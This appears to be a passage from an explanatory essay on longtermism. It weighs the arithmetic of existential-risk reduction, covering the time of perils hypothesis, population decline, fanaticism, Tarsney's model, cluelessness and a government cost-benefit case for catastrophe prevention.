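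If the hypothesis is true, surviving this century could lead to a very long future. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life at today's value. The table assumes a 20% risk per century while the danger lasts.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
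| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The danger therefore has to be short as well as temporary. Thorstad used the analogy of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Working hard to survive Saturday makes sense if the danger lasts only a weekend. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do on Saturday, and might as well enjoy it.

He considered three reasons to expect safety, and found none of them strong enough.

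**Growing wisdom.** Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its technology. Thorstad objected that neither explained why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk so much. For example, a world government would have more reason than a national one to prevent extinction, because it would represent more people. But it would have at most twenty times as much reason as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as much as China or India, which each have more than 15%. A fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. The comparison is loose, since having twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction need not make the risk twenty times lower.

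Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as societies get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad thought this was among the best arguments for the hypothesis. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, while the people most worried about extinction mainly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids from Earth could direct one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumed that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

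Settling several planets could help a civilisation survive an asteroid impact or a supervolcano on one of them. But Ord estimates that natural risks are a tiny part of the total existential risk, and a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars. The distances between stars might protect settlements, but only after many thousands of years.

Thorstad left out a fourth argument, that advanced AI could end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He wrote in a footnote that the question was too difficult to settle in one paper. This is a significant gap, because surviving the arrival of superintelligence is one of the most direct ways a dangerous century could lead to safe ones.

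The constant-risk model also implies that even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century gives humanity almost no chance of lasting ten billion years. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* pointed this out and found it absurd. The conclusion is surprising, but that isn't evidence that the risk will fall.

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, took the opposite approach to Thorstad's and modelled near-term risk as a single event at the start of the future. If the risk is 20%, reducing it by one percentage point raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, which increases the expected value of the future by 1.25%. If 10^14 lives would follow survival, that reduction is worth 10^12 lives. If the 20% risk recurs every century, the same reduction is worth 5 × 10^8 lives. Ord called his treatment "highly simplified" and said that a full account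 would have to represent uncertainty about how risk changes over time.

### How much credence lasting safety needs

The time of perils hypothesis can matter even if we are not confident in it. Newberry wrote that a vast expected future "requires only a small degree of credence" in the most expansive possibilities. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues similarly in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that, with an estimated 10^52 future people, even a small chance that Thorstad's model is wrong leaves a great deal at stake.

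If only lives on Earth are counted, the credence needed in lasting safety is small but not negligible. Suppose the risk this century is one in six and 10^14 lives will follow if humanity survives. Removing the risk is then worth about 1.7 × 10^13 lives, compared with 10^10 lives in the constant-risk model. A credence of 1 in 1,700 in lasting safety after this century is therefore enough to double the value of removing the risk, and a credence of 1% makes it about 18 times as valuable. But if the danger lasts for 50 centuries, even certainty of safety afterwards adds fewer than 2.5 × 10^9 lives to that value.

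Critics can reply that a credence should reflect evidence, and that 1% isn't justified just because it sounds modest. *High risk, low reward* also argues that the evidence suggests risk will rise. If risk is high because technology has become more destructive, more powerful technology should make later centuries even more dangerous. Anyone who expects safety needs to explain why our ability to control technology will overtake our ability to do harm and stay ahead for thousands of centuries.

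This reply is a good reason to lower one's credence in the time of perils hypothesis, but it does not seem strong enough to push it below 1 in 1,700. Thorstad shows that the arguments for lasting safety are incomplete, but not that lasting safety is nearly impossible, and he did not address the argument from AI. For the Earth scenario, the hypothesis therefore probably raises the value of reducing risk well above the value of one century. For the Solar System scenario, a credence of about 1 in 10^16 would be enough, which is too small for any evidence about the future to confirm or rule out. Whether anyone should act on such a small credence is a question about fanaticism rather than the size of the future.

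### Will people fill the space?

Newberry assumed that humanity would settle the Solar System "up to the limit of its carrying capacity", and that Earth's population would hold steady at 11 billion. Thorstad objected that how many people a place can support is a different question from how many will live there. Food limited population for most of history, but people in rich countries now have far fewer children than they could feed.

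In *With a Whimper*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) calculated what would happen if low birth rates continued. They mainly criticised the 500-million-year future in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, and mentioned Newberry's similar calculations in a footnote. They followed the UN's projection to 2100 and assumed that every country would then move to the American rate of 1.66 children per woman. On those assumptions, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion already have been, so four-fifths of all human lives would already have begun.

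The calculation resembles the constant-risk model, with a shrinking population in place of a shrinking chance of survival. A population needs about 2.05 children per woman to replace itself, so at 1.66 each generation is about 81% the size of the one before. If the first generation has 4.2 billion births (140 million a year for 30 years), the total is 4.2 billion ÷ (1 − 0.81), or roughly 22 billion. The full projection is a little higher because world fertility takes time to fall.

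The exact fertility rate makes little difference. At 1.8 children per woman, as in South America, the shares that Geruso and Spears report imply about 36 billion more births, and at South Korea's rate of 1.0 about 20 billion. In the AI calculation, 30 billion future lives would mean that $100 saves 0.03 lives, only slightly more than the same amount spent on bednets.

Several things could reverse the decline:

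- **Recovery:** Geruso and Spears found 27 countries with good records in which women's average number of children over a lifetime had fallen below 1.9. It had not risen above 2 again in any of them. They also cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300.
- **High-fertility groups:** Communities such as the Amish could in principle make up a growing share of the population. But birth rates are falling in high-fertility groups too, and many of their children leave. One simulation suggested that the process would take about seven centuries to have a major effect worldwide.
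- **Technology:** Artificial wombs or automated childcare could make it easier to have children. Thorstad replied that washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline so far.

These answers are stronger for the next century or two than for the next million years. Decades of low fertility in the 27 countries are very little evidence about how people will live in the year 3000. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf makes a related criticism of Spears and Geruso's 2025 book *After the Spike*, saying they dismiss the possibility that future generations will develop different preferences.

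The figure of 30 billion also depends on the decline continuing until almost nobody is left. Geruso and Spears themselves wrote that there is "something silly" about following the projection down forever. If births levelled off at 10 million a year, about 7% of today's number, 10^13 people would be born over a million years. That is a tenth of Newberry's estimate for Earth and more than 300 times the depopulation figure. Low birth rates reduce the total that much only if they continue indefinitely or lead to extinction.

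Geruso and Spears were mainly concerned that a small population might be easier to wipe out and might lack the scientists and industry to recover from a disaster. Their chapter appeared in the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*. *Depopulation and longtermism*, a summary by one of them, calls depopulation "a risk, not a certainty" and leaves open whether the population would stabilise after falling to a few hundred million. On this view, low fertility is a further source of existential risk, and its effect on the expected number of lives depends on how much it raises that risk.

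Population decline matters more for the space scenarios, because Newberry's totals require people to multiply until they use most of the Sun's energy. A civilisation that settled the Solar System but stayed at 10 billion people would have 2.5 × 10^17 lives over 25 million centuries, about two billion times fewer than he estimated. Digital people may be an exception. Thorstad noted that their designers could program them to value expansion, which would make them far more likely than humans to fill the available space.

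## The objection that such numbers should not decide what we do

A person can accept every figure in Newberry's table and still deny that those figures should determine where money goes. Often they object to fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any certain but modest good. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also applies the term to disasters, where a fanatic would make large sacrifices to lower the chance of an extreme catastrophe very slightly.

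In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill compared saving a thousand people for certain with taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but taking it almost certainly means that the thousand die and no one is saved. Greaves and MacAskill agreed that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand, and they regarded fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

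### Two different small probabilities

The argument for spending on the far future can involve two small probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the credence that humanity will have a vast future, for example by settling the Solar System. The other is the chance that a particular donation determines whether humanity gets that future.

Greaves and MacAskill assume that a $10,000 gift to AI safety has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe. Their low estimate also relies on a one-in-a-billion credence in settling the Solar System, so the chance that the gift secures that future is 1 in 10^19. Their restricted estimate of 10^14 lives leaves out space settlement, but the gift's chance of averting a catastrophe is still 1 in 10 billion. On that estimate, the gift saves 10,000 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 if spent on bednets, but it almost certainly achieves nothing.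 Using the Earth-only figure therefore answers people who find space settlement far-fetched, but not people who object to acting on very small chances of success.

Greaves and MacAskill replied that the chances are not so small for a whole society. People sensibly wear a helmet or a seat belt to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is roughly the risk of cycling 35 miles or driving 500. Spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is ten times as high. (They wrote $10 billion in this passage, but their figure for the individual donor follows only from $1 billion.) They conceded that the case is less clear for an individual donor, because few everyday decisions depend on a chance of 1 in 10 billion. They trusted the intuition about societies more than the one about individuals, and tentatively concluded that fanaticism does not defeat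 their argument.

The donor's case is hard to separate from society's. If 100,000 people each give $10,000, together they supply the $1 billion. If each of them follows a rule of ignoring a 1 in 10 billion chance, the group ignores a 1 in 100,000 chance, which most people would think a government should take. This is a good reason to reject rules that assess each gift in isolation, though it does not show that 1 in 100,000 is the right figure.

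### Tarsney's model

Preventing a catastrophe now might also make little difference to the distant future, because something else could later cancel the effect. Tarsney (2023) modelled this possibility in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. Thorstad adapted this model, which compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on global health. Tarsney valued the global health spending at 10,000 years of healthy life and used his own population figures instead of Newberry's.

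In the model, the extinction project slightly raises the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years. After that, "exogenous nullifying events" can cancel its effect. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the project saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere to take its place. If these events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the project still matters after t more years is e^(−rt). Its expected value is:

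p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars settled by time t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of surviving the first thousand years. Settlers spread in all directions, so the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Tarsney assumed 300 million people per star; Newberry's figure for the Solar System is tens of billions of times larger.

He also chose a very low value for p. He supposed that if humanity devoted all its labour to survival for a thousand years, its chances would improve by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^-14. The results below are multiples of the good that the global health spending does.

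| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Humanity settles the stars | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If humanity stays on Earth, the project is the better choice only when the rate is below about 1 in 80 million a year. Tarsney thought this very demanding, since the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone be higher. But the result depends heavily on p. Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures imply that the same $1 million would reduce risk by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's p. If that whole reduction lasted through the first thousand years, the project would be the better choice at any rate below 0.6% a year, even if humanity stayed on Earth.

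Tarsney argued that we should spread our credence over many values instead of choosing one. In a 2020 draft of the paper, he gave a 1 in 1,000 credence to interstellar settlement and the same to a rate of one in a million a year or lower. He also gave a 1% credence to travel at 80% of the speed of light and a one-in-a-million credence to stars that each support 10^25 digital lives. With these credences, the project does billions of times more good than the draft's benchmark of cash transfers to people in extreme poverty. But if the four assumptions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 1 in 10^14, before considering whether the money makes any difference.

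The draft also proposed a test for how far a choice depends on such remote possibilities. The test is to remove the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and see how large that probability must be before the ranking changes. On pessimistic assumptions, removing outcomes with a probability of about 10^-18 could be enough to make the short-term option better. On optimistic assumptions, it might take 10^-8 or more. Tarsney said these numbers should not be taken too literally.

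He concluded that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on "Pascalian" probabilities, meaning tiny chances of astronomically large benefits. The label comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

### The cost of ignoring long shots

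Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why the obvious remedy of ignoring very small probabilities is harder than it sounds. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting any extra life is below 1 in 10^21.

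Any theory of how to value such gambles must do at least one of three things:

- **Recklessness:** prefer a tiny chance of a large enough reward to any sure benefit, however good.
- **Timidity:** at some point, turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the reward to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

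The simplest timid theory puts an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. If no future, however large, can be worth more than 10^15 lives, a one-in-a-billion credence in a Solar System future of 10^27 lives adds at most a million lives to the expected total, instead of 10^18. The Earth scenario, with 10^14 lives, would then dominate the total. Such a limit could remove the effect of Newberry's largest numbers and leave the Earth-only argument largely unchanged.

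Timid theories have other drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas argue that under these theories, the best choice depends on events in remote places and times that we cannot affect. If value has a limit, for instance, the best choice depends on how much value past civilisations have already produced. Timid theories also tend to require us to be extremely averse to risk, and they still recommend some strange long shots.

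Reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any finite payoff that is certain. Someone who uses recklessness to defend acting on a tiny chance of 10^54 lives must therefore explain why a tiny chance of infinite value shouldn't matter more.

Greaves and MacAskill cited an earlier version of Beckstead and Thomas's paper as evidence that avoiding fanaticism "might come at too high a price". But Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible, so their paradox gives no clear reason to prefer fanaticism. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that some theories may ignore small probabilities and still favour the far future.

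### Invented figures and cluelessness

Other critics doubt that we can put numbers on these chances at all. Before Newberry's report appeared, some had complained that the 2019 draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper compared GiveWell's estimates for bednets, which come from data, with invented figures for AI. They objected that the expected value formula treats both alike.

A related but less convincing claim is that the expected size of the future is undefined, because there are infinitely many possible futures and no single correct way to count them. Newberry's readers assign credences to four broad scenarios, and these credences can sum to 1 however many detailed futures each scenario contains. The expected size becomes undefined only if someone gives enough weight to an endless series of ever larger futures.

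Greaves and MacAskill had "some sympathy" with the complaint about arbitrary figures, but argued that a set of credences can be unreasonable even when there is no watertight argument against it, and that the credences needed to defeat their conclusion are unreasonable. Some philosophers prefer to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one when evidence is thin. On this view, AI spending is definitely better than bednets only if it is better at every probability in the range. Greaves and MacAskill doubted that any reasonable range would include probabilities low enough to make bednets better, though they were less sure of this than of their claim about single credences.

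Their restricted estimate gives AI spending a 4,000-fold advantage over bednets, but the published estimates they cite for the risk of an extinction-level pandemic differ by a factor of 12,000. A reasonable range for AI may not be much narrower.

"Cluelessness" is the worry that we cannot tell whether our actions will make the far future better or worse. Even a shopping trip can change who is born centuries from now. Greaves and MacAskill accepted this but argued that such effects cancel out in expectation, because we have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. AI safety work is different because it aims at a particular result.

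Greaves and MacAskill also considered a more serious version of the objection. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. We may be missing something equally important. They replied that a decision can be rational on the available evidence even if it turns out badly, and that a model can include a category for possibilities nobody has thought of. This defends the medieval planner's rationality but gives little reassurance that the plan would have done any good.

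They also discussed ambiguity aversion, the preference for gambles with known odds. They argued that an altruist should worry about ambiguity in how the world will go, not in how much difference their own gift makes. The risk of extinction is already highly ambiguous, and funding pandemic preparedness need not make it more ambiguous. They also considered ambiguity aversion irrational, although some philosophers defend it.

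The Latecomer's *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future* goes further, arguing that no one can justifiably believe that an action today will have a non-negligible positive effect more than a billion years from now. It therefore gives no weight to the welfare of anyone living that far ahead. This cutoff would still leave all of Newberry's Earth scenario, which lasts only a million years, and about 10^26 lives in the first billion years of his biological Solar System scenario.

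A shorter horizon makes much more difference. The Latecomer accepts that we can guess at consequences over the next hundred years and "maybe the thousand-year future". At 11 billion lives per century, the next thousand years would contain 110 billion lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's AI assumptions, $100 would then save 0.11 lives, still about four times as many as the same money would save if spent on bednets.

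### Whose benefits count

Expected value adds up everyone's chances of benefiting, however small. Many moral philosophers reject this kind of addition, at least in some cases. They think we should save one person from death rather than any number of people from headaches.

In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) applied this to the far future, in response to Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft, which predates Newberry's report. In one of his examples, Sarah can give $1 million to a charity that makes cash transfers to about a thousand very poor households, or to an institute that does research on AI. Each household would get a large and certain benefit, while each future person would get only a tiny chance of one and so has a much weaker claim on Sarah's money. If she should meet the strongest individual claims first, she should give to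 the households.

Heikkinen similarly argued about extinction that, even if coming into existence benefits a person, the benefit is plausibly smaller than that of escaping extreme poverty. He concluded that longtermists should argue against these moral views directly instead of claiming that longtermism is compatible with them.

His example, however, does not cover gaps in expected value as large as those Greaves and MacAskill estimate. Heikkinen allowed that total benefits matter too, because otherwise one identified person would always outweigh any number of statistical ones. He therefore stipulated that the AI donation has a higher expected value than the cash transfers, "but not by an overwhelmingly large amount". On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, AI spending does 40 trillion times as much good as bednets, and even on the restricted estimate it does 4,000 times as much.

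Greaves and MacAskill answered the objection with cases such as voting in a general election or fighting in the Second World War. One more voter or soldier makes a tiny difference to any particular person's prospects, yet people sometimes have a duty to take part. They admitted in a footnote that none of their cases involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, whereas choosing AI research over bednets might.

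Another moral objection is that people who never exist lose nothing. If so, extinction is bad for those who die in it, but not because it prevents 10^14 later lives. Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of a takeover by AI, or by a dictator using AI, which would make future lives worse without reducing their number. Even someone who does not want to prevent extinction, because they think the future will contain more suffering than happiness, could think it good to prevent such a takeover.

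This reply does not fit easily with their restricted estimate, which gives no credence to digital people. They acknowledged that after an AI takeover the population might consist almost entirely of AI systems, whose welfare would matter only if they were conscious. Someone who rejects both digital people and the value of creating new lives is therefore left mainly with the scenario of a dictator ruling over a large human population.

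That person might also say that we cannot wrong future people by choices that determine who they will be. Greaves and MacAskill thought this argument would also undermine the case for climate policy, which changes who will be born too. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet alive, but governments clearly ought to act on it.

### A case based on people alive now

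One can argue for preventing catastrophes without settling any of these disputes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, another chapter from *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend much more on prevention even if future generations do not matter at all. They cite Greaves and MacAskill's discussion of the size of the future but use none of its numbers.

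They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Their calculation is:

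- A set of programmes costing less than $400 billion reduces the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- This lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

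Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the programmes would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

The argument avoids fanaticism, because a government would be paying for at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. But it still relies on judgement where data are missing. Shulman and Thornley support the reduction of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the programmes would fail the test if they reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

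The total is also little evidence about AI in particular. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, compared with about $300 billion for defence against biological threats. They don't separately estimate what the AI spending would achieve. To pass the same test on its own, the AI spending would need about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe within the decade. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply a 1 in 10,000 chance for that sum, but over a century and only if the effect grows in proportion to the spending.

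The argument also doesn't show that preventing catastrophes is the best use of a donation. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, at a cost of up to $80,000 per life. Even a reduction of 0.5 points could cost up to $16,000 per life, whereas bednets save a life for about $4,000. The programmes can be good value for a government that already spends millions of dollars to save one of its citizens, even if spending the same money on bednets would do more for people alive now.

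Shulman and Thornley accept that their argument gives little support to projects that mainly benefit future people, such as refuges where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild. It also does not justify imposing extreme costs on people today, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk. They argue that governments would not lose much by forgoing such measures, because the most effective ways to reduce existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure adds less.

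For refuges, they would count what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern for the future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year.
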